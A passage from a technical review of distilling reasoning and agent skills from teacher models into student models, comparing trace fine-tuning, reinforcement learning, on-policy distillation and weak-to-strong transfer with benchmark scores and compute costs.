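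A rough count of the information in the s1 set's 4.7 million tokens can't settle whether this reading is right, because the result depends on a guess about how much the student learns from each token. At about 100 bits per 10,000 tokens, the guess used in the earlier illustration, the whole set carries some 47,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. Competition mathematics doesn't fit into 6 kilobytes, so this estimate favours the reading. At three bits per token, the set would hold about 1.8 megabytes, more than all of R1-Zero's verdicts together.

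Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5-32B reached 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, while Qwen1.5-32B reached only 10.0%. The models have the same architecture and size, but Alibaba pretrained the newer one on better data, especially in mathematics and code. This is the strongest evidence that the skill came from pretraining. However, the same result would be expected if the models learned the skill from the traces, because a model that lacks basic mathematics would learn little from advanced solutions. The comparison also doesn't measure how much each model improved from fine-tuning.

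Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned eight models on 17,000 R1 traces. Seven improved noticeably, but Llama-3.1-8B barely gained. They also gave the untuned models many tries at each problem in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions, and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. Fine-tuning helped about as much as allowing 2 to 16 tries. Untuned Llama solved under 10% even with eight tries, so it had little existing ability for the traces to draw out.

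Yue and colleagues found much the same limit for RL, but R1's 7-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, went beyond it. R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student reached 50.4% on the AIME. A small set of traces seems mostly to draw out abilities the student already has, while a very large one can add to them.

**Corrupted traces.** Li and colleagues also corrupted 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, and averaged each resulting model's scores on four mathematics tests.

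| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

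Scrambling the order of the steps in the training traces eliminated the gain, while putting wrong numbers in them did much less harm. A student model trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of its answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had written anything to reconsider. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn the structure of long reasoning and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact.

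Calling the effect "minimal" is too strong. Correct traces raised the average by 9.6 points, and wrong answers removed a third of that gain, while random digits removed nearly half. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many valid steps. Still, the result fits with OpenThoughts, where filtering answers didn't help the students, and with s1, where a grading model judged only 53.6% of the traces correct.

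Much of what the students learned was to write longer answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, the average answer to a 2024 AIME problem grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. Training on short textbook-style solutions instead lowered the score below that of the untuned model. But extra compute alone doesn't explain the gain, because majority voting over 64 answers from the untuned model did not match s1.

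**Reasoning text in pretraining.** A base model might also have gained its latent skill from an earlier reasoning model's output in its training data. As with Qwen2-Math-7B, the release date makes this unlikely for Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, the same month as o1. Since then, developers have published large sets of R1 traces, including the 1.4 million examples in AM. A newer base model may well have been trained on some of them, in which case a skill that looked latent in a small-set experiment would have come from RL on another model.

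### Who paid for the skill

If traces only draw out a skill the base model already has, the developer that pretrained the model paid for most of that skill. For s1 and LIMO, that was Alibaba. The teacher's RL run would have contributed a way of working that fits into a thousand examples, which a developer could pass to each new base model for a few GPU-hours. This would spread the cost of RL over many models, but each student's own pretraining would limit its ability, and going further would mean paying for a better base model.

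If students learn new methods from the traces, those are methods the teacher found by RL. The cost of training the teacher is then spread across its students, and each skill the teacher lacks needs a new RL run, however good the base model is.

The evidence suggests that traces both teach students new skills and draw out abilities they gained in pretraining. A strong 32-billion-parameter model gets most of its improvement from the first thousand traces, which are probably too few to teach it much. Small models keep improving past a million traces, which is hard to explain unless they are learning new skills. A strong model's reasoning after distillation therefore depends more on pretraining than a weak model's does.

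These results don't show that the RL was unnecessary, because Google's reasoning model generated the s1 traces and R1 generated some of LIMO's. Training on traces written entirely by people would better test whether a thousand good examples are enough, but neither s1 nor LIMO did this.

### Traces or a larger model

A developer with a fixed budget can also skip the traces and fine-tune a larger model on ordinary short answers. *Scale or Reason?* tests this option with one teacher, Qwen3-235B, whose reasoning mode can be switched off. The teacher answered every prompt twice, once with a trace and once without. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other, using 1.3 million general examples or 300,000 in mathematics, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. A panel of three other models scored the answers by majority vote.

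At equal size, traces usually win. The table gives the results for students trained on the general examples.

| Student parameters | Open-ended maths, plain | Open-ended maths, traces | General multiple choice, plain | General multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
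| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 90.4% |

Traces are 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so training on them takes more compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the same 7-billion-parameter student matched a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on traces, with 1.6 times less compute. On most tasks, using the compute to train a larger student on plain answers worked as well as or better than using it to train a smaller one on traces.

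The exception is open-ended tasks, where the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one, with students of 7 billion parameters or more. It is unclear how strong this exception is, because one analysis in the paper finds that no student trained on traces matched a plain one at equal training compute, while another finds that students trained on traces do better from 7 billion parameters up. The gap did narrow as the students grew. The highest plain score on open-ended mathematics in the table is 53.6%, so a developer who wants 70% or more would need a plain student well beyond 14 billion parameters, which the researchers didn't train.

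Students trained on traces wrote about 7 times as much as plain models of the same size on open-ended questions and 10 to 15 times as much on multiple choice. Their wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as their right ones, so the weakest students also wasted the most computation. A larger plain model answers faster than a smaller reasoning model but takes up more memory.

The compute figures leave out generating the training text and pretraining the student's base model. The teacher had to write 5 to 20 times as much text for traces as for plain answers, so counting generation would make plain answers look even better. Counting pretraining would have the opposite effect, because a larger student starts from a larger base model, which cost more to pretrain. Alibaba paid for the pretraining, so it is free to anyone who downloads the model but expensive for a developer that has to pretrain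 its own.

Most of the benefit doesn't require a full set of traces. In one experiment, students trained on plain answers first and on traces afterwards. A 25% share of traces captured most of the gain on open-ended mathematics, and such mixtures were as efficient as full trace distillation on open-ended tasks generally. If a trace is $L$ times as long as a plain answer and makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the examples, training costs

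$$(1-\rho) + \rho L$$

times as much as training on plain answers alone. With $L = 10$ and $\rho = 0.25$ that is 3.25, compared with 10 for traces only. The teacher's writing gets cheaper by the same factor.

Shuffling the two kinds of example together had a different effect. When traces made up 25 to 50% of the mix, students improved substantially at mathematics while still writing short answers. Above 50%, they reasoned at length on everything. The improvement without longer answers is evidence that traces do more than make students write longer.

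The main findings held with a second teacher from Nvidia and with Google's Gemma 3 models as students. The largest students had 14 billion parameters, so the study doesn't cover the 32-billion-parameter students that did well after training on a thousand traces. It also doesn't include RL.

### Unfamiliar problems

Some of LIMO's results suggest that its student learned more than how to do AIME problems, which high AIME scores alone would not show. None of the 817 training problems is in Chinese, but the student scored 75.4% on the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics league, against 27.3% for the untuned model. On graduate entrance exams, also in Chinese, the score rose from 48.2% to 73.4%.

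s1 scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME and 26.7% on the 2025 exam. When Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 rewrite the traces for the same 1,000 questions, the student trained on them scored 56.7% and 50.0%, solving seven more problems on the 2025 exam. Such a large effect from changing the teacher suggests that students learn more from traces than a habit of careful work.

The OpenThoughts student's score also fell on the newer exam, from 69.0% to 53.3%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 10.2%, below the untuned model's 12.7%. None of the seven other reasoning models in that comparison, including three trained partly or wholly by RL, beat the untuned model either. Scores this low are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about reasoning, but they suggest that traces don't supply missing knowledge.

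Training on a narrow set of traces can make a student worse at other tasks. In *Scale or Reason?*, students trained only on mathematics traces scored lower on general open-ended tasks than students trained on plain answers to the same questions, by 23.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 11.2 at 3 billion and 1.6 at 14 billion. Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter students kept most of their general ability after training on mathematics and programming traces, although they got worse at grade-school mathematics in other languages. A large student can therefore learn to reason from traces in one or two domains without losing much elsewhere, while a small one needs traces from every domain it will work in, which adds to $C_{traces}$.

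## Experiments on long tasks with many steps

Most of the students so far answered single questions in thousands of tokens. An agent works over many turns, and researchers usually call the record of its episode a trajectory. A student trained on a trajectory learns to predict only the teacher's reasoning and actions, because tools produced the rest of the text.

Long episodes should make distillation more valuable, because they raise the cost of RL, but harder, because they give the student more chances to make mistakes.

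### Coding agents that learn from traces

SWE-bench Verified, the usual test for coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that failing tests pass. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained agents for this test without any RL, using traces they made themselves.

1. Pick a function from one of 121 code repositories and tell the teacher, vaguely, that it has a certain kind of bug.
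2. Let the teacher make a change, then have it describe the change as a request to the project's maintainers.
3. Give the teacher only that description and have it try to reproduce the change.
4. Count how many lines of the original change reappear.

Counting matching lines takes less computation than running tests, but even this check proved unnecessary. Traces with no matching lines trained students as well as perfect matches did, at every training-set size up to 7,400 examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that students can still learn from a failed repair how to find the relevant code and turn an intention into an edit.

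The table compares agents on SWE-bench Verified, each with a 32,000-token context window. The four trained models all started from Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None for this task | 24.4% |
| SkyRL-Agent | RL | 39.4% |
| DeepSWE | RL | 42.2% |
| Student of GLM-4.5-Air | Traces | 46.6% |
| Student of GLM-4.6 | Traces | 49.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | Teacher | 50.5% |
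| GLM-4.6, 357 billion parameters | Teacher | 60.8% |

Both students, each trained on traces from a pool of about 72,000, beat the RL-trained agents. One scored 4 points below its teacher, and the other scored 11 points below a much larger teacher. The two teachers were equally effective when training sets were small, and the stronger one produced better students only when they had many traces.

Generating the traces and training a student good enough to beat earlier fully open models took 40 GPU-days, or about $2,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that matching SkyRL-Agent costs 26 times less this way than by RL. That estimate excludes the cost of training the GLM models. The RL runs were also small, with about 4,500 training tasks each, so they are a weak guide to what a large company could achieve with RL.

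The same method can adapt a student to one codebase. A student trained on 8,000 traces from a single project, at a cost of about $1,300, scored 52.2% on problems from the Django web framework, compared with its teacher's 51.2%. It matched the teacher on a second project but trailed by 6 points on a third. In the cost formula, each new codebase adds its own $C_{traces}$ but no new $C_{teacher}$. Shen and colleagues expect students to exceed their teachers only slightly, and think RL may be the only way forward once no stronger teacher exists.

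In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training extends beyond software repair. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 traces written by GLM-4.7 and evaluated it on seven benchmarks, including ones for finance, medical records and general assistance. The fine-tuned model averaged 44.8%, compared with 22.8% for the untuned model and about 27% for each of two models trained by RL on software tasks. It scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

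Several findings from single-answer distillation also held for agents. The strongest of the five teachers tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the worst students. Its student scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, while GLM-4.7's student scored 8.6%. Extra attempts at the same tasks stopped helping beyond about 30,000 traces, but scores kept rising when some of the tasks were rewritten to add variety. A developer therefore has to pay for new tasks as well as for the teacher's time.

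### RL before and after the traces

Raoof and colleagues also compared RL and traces on one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| RL only | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 mixed traces | 24.3% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 software-repair traces | 23.7% | 6.7% |
| Software-repair traces, then RL | 35.7% | 13.5% |

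RL alone achieved almost nothing, because the untuned model rarely completed a task and had few successes to learn from. After a modest amount of trace distillation, RL raised the SWE-bench score by 12 points. The RL problems were single Python functions of about 20 lines, with no project to explore. The agent still learned a short routine of looking, editing and submitting from them, which replaced its long loops of searching. Some of the skill needed for long tasks may therefore come from RL on short tasks that take little compute, although this result comes from one small model that started out weak.

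The RL run used 24 chips for about 46 hours, or 1,100 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning on 10,000 traces took 160 GPU-hours on newer chips, so 100,000 traces would take about 1,600 at the same settings. A student trained on 100,000 traces averaged 27.4% over the seven benchmarks, and the student trained with few traces plus RL averaged 27.9%. The two methods used roughly the same amount of compute and scored about the same. Another student could be trained on the same traces but would need its own RL run.

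### Learning from actions alone

The strongest agents are closed models whose developers hide the reasoning and return at most a summary. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested how much of a teacher's skill a student can learn without seeing the teacher's reasoning. They used the open 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 as the teacher and trained students on its reasoning and actions, on its actions alone, or on its actions with a summary of one or two sentences before each. In the last two cases, they left the student's reasoning section empty during training and switched its reasoning back on for the test.

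The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps for a user. The students trained on only 250 to 270 traces per benchmark.

| Training | AppWorld, 4 billion parameters | SWE-bench, 4 billion | AppWorld, 32 billion | SWE-bench, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 2.7% | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and actions | 29.2% | 3.9% | 27.8% | 21.1% |
| Actions only | 17.9% | 5.5% | 25.4% | 14.3% |
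| Actions and summaries | 34.5% | 15.1% | 29.8% | 21.7% |
| Teacher | 60.7% | 69.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% |

Students trained only on the teacher's actions learned part of its policy, its way of choosing the next step. Adding summaries of its reasoning worked at least as well as adding the full reasoning, though the advantage was statistically significant only for the small student on SWE-bench. The students still scored far below the teacher.

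A stronger closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, helped more. It solves 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks, and training on its actions and the summaries that OpenAI returns brought the two students to 48.2% and 59.1%. On SWE-bench, training on 2,970 successful traces brought them to 27.8% and 35.2%, compared with 88.2% for the teacher.

These results depended on removing the visible commentary around each action. When Kopiczko and colleagues left it in, the small student trained on Luna's actions scored 5.6% on AppWorld, down from 35.1%. This effect might partly explain why GPT-5.3-Codex was such a poor teacher in Raoof and colleagues' experiments.

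**Effects on the student's own reasoning.** To protect the students' existing abilities, the researchers drew about 15% of every update from each student's old answers to unrelated prompts and penalised it for drifting from them. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% on the 2025 AIME before training. Afterwards it scored 74.2% if trained on the teacher's full reasoning, 73.3% on summaries and 71.7% on actions alone. The largest loss is about four answers out of 120, which could be chance. Without the old answers, training on the full reasoning lowered the score to 68.9%.

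Training changed the student's style of reasoning more than its ability. Its median reasoning per turn fell from 541 tokens to 219 when it was trained on actions alone, 70 with the teacher's reasoning and 49 with summaries. The student trained on the teacher's reasoning also copied its phrasing and almost stopped using "Wait", which had appeared in 98% of the student's reasoning sections in the opening turns. After training on actions alone, "Wait" still appeared in 90% of them. A developer can therefore teach an agent new behaviour while keeping most of its own way of reasoning by training on actions alone, though the agent will score lower than one trained on summaries.

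### Distillation, reinforcement learning and both together

Few studies report the costs of both the teacher and the students. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for three small games. Its models write no reasoning. A program turns each situation into a lettered menu of possible actions, and the model picks a letter in a single pass, which makes RL much cheaper. The researchers trained a teacher by RL, had students copy its choices in successful episodes, and then ran RL on the students as well.

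ALFWorld is a text-based game of household chores, such as heating an object and putting it away, with up to 50 steps. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, limited here to 10 actions. In Countdown, the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target in at most three steps. The number in brackets is the GPU-hours used for RL on the teacher, and the hours in the other columns are for RL on the student only.

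| Task and student size | Teacher | RL alone | Distillation alone | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 98.5% [8.0] | 79.9–85.1%, 11.2–14.3 hours | 99.3–100% | 100%, 2.1–2.6 hours |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 98.5% [8.0] | 90.3%, 17 hours | 100% | 100%, 5.1 hours |
| Sokoban, 1.5 billion | 74.2% [2.9] | 77.2% ± 5.2, 3.5–4 hours | 70.3% | 75.5% ± 3.4, 0.8–2.5 hours |
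| Sokoban, 0.5 billion | 74.2% [2.9] | 74.9% ± 11.5, 6.0–6.3 hours | 74.0% | 75.7% ± 4.0, 0.6–2.5 hours |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 67.4% [5.8] | 57.9%, 2.7 hours | 69.3% | 70.2%, 2.6 hours |

On ALFWorld, distillation alone produced students that scored higher than separate RL runs, and it took less compute. Recording the teacher's games took 0.17 hours, and training on them took 0.45 hours for the small student and 1.15 for the large one. Including the teacher's training, the total was about 10 GPU-hours, against 28 to 31 for two separate RL runs. Training the teacher and distilling it into only one student would also have taken less compute than training that student with RL.

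The Sokoban results are less clear. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, distillation alone ended 7 points below a long RL run, and further RL closed most of the gap. Including time spent on the teacher, distillation followed by RL took 3.7 to 5.4 hours, no less than RL alone. A second student would be needed to show a clear saving. The score differences are also close to the variation between runs.

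On Countdown, RL after distillation took as long as RL from scratch, so if every student had this extra RL run, no number of students would save enough compute to make up for training the teacher. The extra run did lead to a score 12 points higher. A developer that stopped at distillation would score less than one point below the teacher and make up for the teacher's 5.8 hours of training with about three students.

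The household game also suited copying especially well. The program kept a list of what the player had already searched and was carrying, so the model didn't have to remember it. Chen and colleagues taught a text-writing model of 1.5 billion parameters to play, and it solved every unseen game with that list and 90.5% without it. In a run that counted the teacher's training, a text-writing student reached 99.3% in 12.7 GPU-hours, while ordinary RL on the same model reached 86.6% in 17.3. The teachers came from the Qwen3.5 family and the students from the older Qwen2.5, so some of the advantage may come from the teachers' better pretraining, which the GPU-hours don't include.

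### On-policy distillation with a live environment

On-policy distillation takes extra time with agents, because each student has to run every episode itself. If the task involves a test suite or a website, $c_{student}$ includes the time spent running the tests or using the website.

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation on tasks too long to fit in the model's context window. The agent must save notes in files and read them back after its earlier context disappears. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher, a Qwen3.8 model, had 27 billion. They also trained another version of the student on task rewards, using the same kind of file notes.

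| Environment | Student before training | RL on task rewards | On-policy distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 77.3% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Software repair | 27.3% | 32.0% | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Building machine-learning models | 46.1% | 38.3% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| Office work | 39.8% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 93.0% |
| Website design | 36.0% | 46.5% | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| Average | 45.3% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 76.0% |

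Every training run used 6,400 student episodes, so on-policy distillation needed as many environment episodes as RL. It improved scores more, by an average of 19 points against 9 for RL. The exception was website design, where the distilled student only matched the teacher and RL exceeded the teacher by 6 points. In software repair, the student closed only 28% of its gap to the teacher, and a 9-billion-parameter student did no better.

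On-policy distillation also fails if the student's own attempts contain nothing useful to correct. Luo and colleagues tested a rival method in which the student rewrites a compact memory at every step. Without first being fine-tuned on traces, the student never submitted a correct answer and scored zero in all five environments. After fine-tuning, it averaged 51.8%.

### Long answers and partial episodes

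The teacher's feedback may get worse as an episode lengthens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* tests this with R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and a teacher made by running more RL on the same model. The researchers capped the student's answers to mathematics problems at six lengths between 500 and 15,000 tokens and trained for 200 steps at each. Caps of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, the gains levelled off or reversed, and late in training the student's agreement with the teacher collapsed, starting at the ends of the answers and spreading backwards.

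They also took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish. The teacher improved accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. A likely cause is that the teacher has to continue reasoning it would never have written. But the test used only the student's longest answers, and by 16,000 tokens many may already have been too flawed for any model to correct. The test also provided no outside information, whereas an agent receives new information from its tools at every turn, which might help a teacher recover.

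If the late feedback is poor, a developer might as well not pay for it, since on-policy distillation can learn from partial attempts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, stop each attempt at a random point and correct for what is missing. With a maximum length $L$, the token at position $t$ survives with probability

$$p_t \approx 1 - \frac{t}{L}$$

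and counts $1/p_t$ times in the update. A token three-quarters of the way to the limit survives in a quarter of the attempts and counts four times, so the average update is the same as with complete attempts. The researchers round the stopping points up to the ends of blocks, which prevents extreme weights on the last tokens.

An attempt that would have filled the whole length loses about half its tokens, and one that would have filled half the length loses a quarter. The method generated 25–48% fewer tokens and trained 1.3 to 2.2 times faster at similar accuracy in tests on mathematics, programming and instruction following, with students of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. An agent that stopped early would also spend less time in its environment, but none of these tests used agents.

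The two findings favor different methods. Random stopping preserves the influence of late tokens, so if the teacher's late feedback is misleading, the student will learn from it as it would from complete attempts. A fixed cutoff removes that feedback but teaches the student nothing about the end of a long task. The better method for agents probably depends on whether the teacher can still judge situations that its own actions would never have led to.

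### Distilling from oneself

A developer without a stronger teacher can use a copy of the student as the teacher, giving the copy extra information during training, such as the result of an action or a successful example. This method, called self-distillation, could matter a great deal at the frontier.

*What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical ALFWorld episode has a dozen actions, of which two or three make a meaningful difference, yet plain RL rewards or punishes all of them equally. Its method uses a copy of the model that knows the outcome. Imitating this copy outright is risky, because it may favour actions that make sense only with that knowledge. The task reward therefore determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and the copy determines only by how much. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 90.0% of ALFWorld tasks,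 14.7 points more than with plain RL.

An independent comparison of similar methods is less encouraging. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, but not Li and colleagues' method, against plain RL of the kind that trained R1. The tests covered four environments and three sizes of Qwen3.5 model, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the 132 training runs took about 12,100 GPU-hours. Plain RL averaged 49.7 across the twelve combinations of environment and model size. Only two of the ten methods did better, averaging 54.3 and 51.3, and they took 17% and 19% more training time.

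In 112 of the 120 comparisons with plain RL, the other method took longer, and in more than half of those 112 it scored lower or tied. Some runs collapsed during training. One method reached 60% on ALFWorld with the 4-billion-parameter model, fell below 5% for a quarter of the training and then recovered to 79%. When Zhong and colleagues gave each method only as much time as plain RL had used, the same method's average on ALFWorld fell from 68% to 38%, below plain RL's 58%.

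Each method had only one training run per combination, so a single collapse can lower a method's average, and another run might change the ranking. The results also aren't evidence against on-policy distillation from a stronger model, which gives the student something it didn't already have. They do suggest that frontier developers can't yet rely on self-distillation to avoid the cost of RL.

### Does the benefit shrink as episodes lengthen?

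The scores in *CoT-Proxy* allow a rough test because the same students learned two kinds of task. The table shows the average number of turns the teacher took and the fraction of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher that the summaries method closed.

| Teacher and task | Teacher's turns | Gap closed, 4 billion parameters | Gap closed, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, AppWorld | 16 | 51% | 37% |
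| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench | 44 | 19% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 17 | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench | 17 | 29% | 36% |

With the open teacher, distillation worked worse on the longer task. But GPT-5.6 Luna took about 17 turns on both tasks, and its students still closed less of the gap on SWE-bench, despite having eleven times as many traces. Something other than the number of turns must make software repair harder to distill, perhaps the knowledge needed to navigate a large program.

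Students also do worse on parts of an episode that their training left out. Shen and colleagues trained on at most 32,000 tokens of each trace. Their student trailed GLM-4.5-Air by 3.9 points when both could use 32,000 tokens and by 5.7 points when both could use 64,000. Longer demonstrations seem to help. Raoof and colleagues got better students by dropping traces of fewer than five turns, even when they matched the total number of training tokens.

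*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) has the cleanest design of the agent studies. It uses the same 59,407 traces throughout and varies only how much of each one the student learns from, from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. This separates the length of the supervision from the choice of tasks, but it does not vary the length of the tasks themselves. Testing whether long tasks are harder to distil would require lengthening one task while keeping the required skill the same, as Foster and colleagues did with their simulated walking robot, and none of these agent studies did that.

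## Experiments that pass reinforcement-learned skill to a larger or different model

In most of the experiments so far, a large model went through RL and smaller students copied it. This spreads the cost of the large model's RL run, which the developer has already paid in full. A developer that has just pretrained a larger or better base model may have no stronger teacher for it to copy, and needs to know whether RL on a small or old model can replace RL on the new one. If it can, $C_{teacher}$ falls to the cost of RL on the cheaper model.

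### Earlier reuse of trained agents

Researchers were transferring RL skill between networks before reasoning models existed. In policy distillation (2015), DeepMind researchers used supervised training to teach one network to act like agents that had learned video games by RL. Kickstarting (2018), also from DeepMind, trained the student with both RL and imitation of the teacher, and reduced the weight on imitation over time so the student could surpass the teacher. Reincarnating RL (2022) proposed that researchers who change an agent's design should start from the previous agent's behaviour or data instead of from scratch.

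In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong language models on labels written by weaker models. The strong models often did better than their supervisors, probably because they already had much of the relevant knowledge and the labels only elicited it. But a student that copies a weak teacher also learns its mistakes, which recent methods mostly try to avoid.

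### Adding a small model's RL to a larger model

A small model that has been through RL differs from an untrained large one in two ways: it has the skill, and it is small. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, separate the two by subtraction. They compare the small model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) after and before RL, and add the difference to the large model's own logits:

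$$\pi_T = \text{softmax}\big(z_{base} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z_{base}$ comes from the large model, $z^{+}$ from the small model after RL and $z^{-}$ from the small model before RL. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and was 1 for mathematics and 0.75 for code. The teacher is this calculated combination rather than a single trained model, and the large model learns from it by ordinary on-policy distillation.

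Suppose the large model is choosing between "So" and "But", with logits of 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. In the small model, RL left the logit for "So" unchanged and raised the logit for "But" by 1.5. Adding these changes to the large model's logits gives 2 and 2.5, which raises the probability of "But" to 62%. The small model's logits before RL don't affect the result, because only the change is added.

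The large model was Qwen3-8B and the small one Qwen3-4B. The table shows average scores on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4B before RL | 14.9% | 54.8% |
| 4B after RL (the teacher) | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| 8B before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| 8B, fine-tuned on the teacher's traces | 45.7% | 59.7% |
| 8B, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% | 58.7% |
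| 8B, the new method | 51.8% | 60.9% |

In mathematics, a student that copied the teacher scored just below it, while a student trained with the new method scored three points above it. In code, the student stayed just below the teacher, but RL had added only 6.7 points to the small model there, so there was less to pass on. The method can also combine specialists. A single student that learned from a mathematics expert and a code expert averaged 52.1% in mathematics and 61.1% in code.

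Going by the listed settings, RL used about half a million attempts to teach the small model the skill, and distillation used only 6,400 to pass it on. The distillation ran for 100 steps of about 17 minutes each on two GPUs, or 58 GPU-hours in total.

Yu and colleagues report no RL run on the 8B model, so their experiment can't show whether the transfer replaces such a run or only recovers part of its benefit. They also ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, and the untrained 4B model scored 21.6% on the 2024 AIME. In another team's experiments, apparently with the mode on, the same untrained model scored 72.5%, above the 68.9% that the 8B student reached after training. Alibaba had therefore already trained these models to reason at length, and the small model's RL may mostly have restored that ability. The student's GPQA score rose from 38.9% to 56.5% after training on mathematics alone,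 which fits this reading.

### Comparisons with RL on the larger model

Other teams have run the missing comparison on similar models. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the same before-and-after difference as a reward. Each token in the large model's attempt earns

$$r_t = \log \pi^{+}(y_t) - \log \pi^{-}(y_t)$$

where $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the small model after and before RL, and a penalty keeps the large model near its starting point. If RL on the small model had fully converged under a similar penalty, the sum of these token rewards over a whole attempt would equal the attempt's original reward, up to a scale and a constant for each question. Real runs stop earlier, and *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), which builds on the method, doesn't assume convergence.

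The teacher was the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Another team had trained it further with RL, raising its 2024 AIME score from 28.5% to 51.3%. The student was the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which started at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the weaker teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while the new method raised it to 63.1%.

For the comparison with RL, Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 RL steps on the 1.5B model themselves, which took about 160 hours on 32 chips. The same number of steps on the 7B model took about 320 hours. If both runs used 32 chips, they took about 5,100 and 10,200 chip-hours respectively.

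| Route to a better 7B model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| RL on the 7B model | 10,240 |
| RL on the 1.5B model, then transfer | 5,152 |
| Transfer to one more model | 32 |

Transferring skill from the small model gave higher scores on the 2025 AIME than RL on the 7B model in about the same elapsed time, except when the skill came from an early checkpoint of the small run. On these figures, the method is worthwhile even for a single student, and each later student takes little extra time. However, the small run took half as long as the large one, though the models' sizes would suggest a fifth. Both runs also had the same number of steps, and 1,500 may be too few for the 7B model to reach its best score.

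*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods against RL on Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-4B models as teachers. Its table covers the AIME, Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about who is lying) and string manipulation. The scores for trained students are averages of five checkpoints over 150 updates, so they depend on how fast a student learned as well as how well it performed at the end.

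| 8B model | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.6% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| RL | 46.6% | 54.2% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.9% | 55.0% | 35.1% |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 35.0% | 49.2% | 29.2% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 53.0% | 59.5% | 35.2% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 66.9% | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| *4B teacher* | 42.5% | 57.5% | 32.0% |

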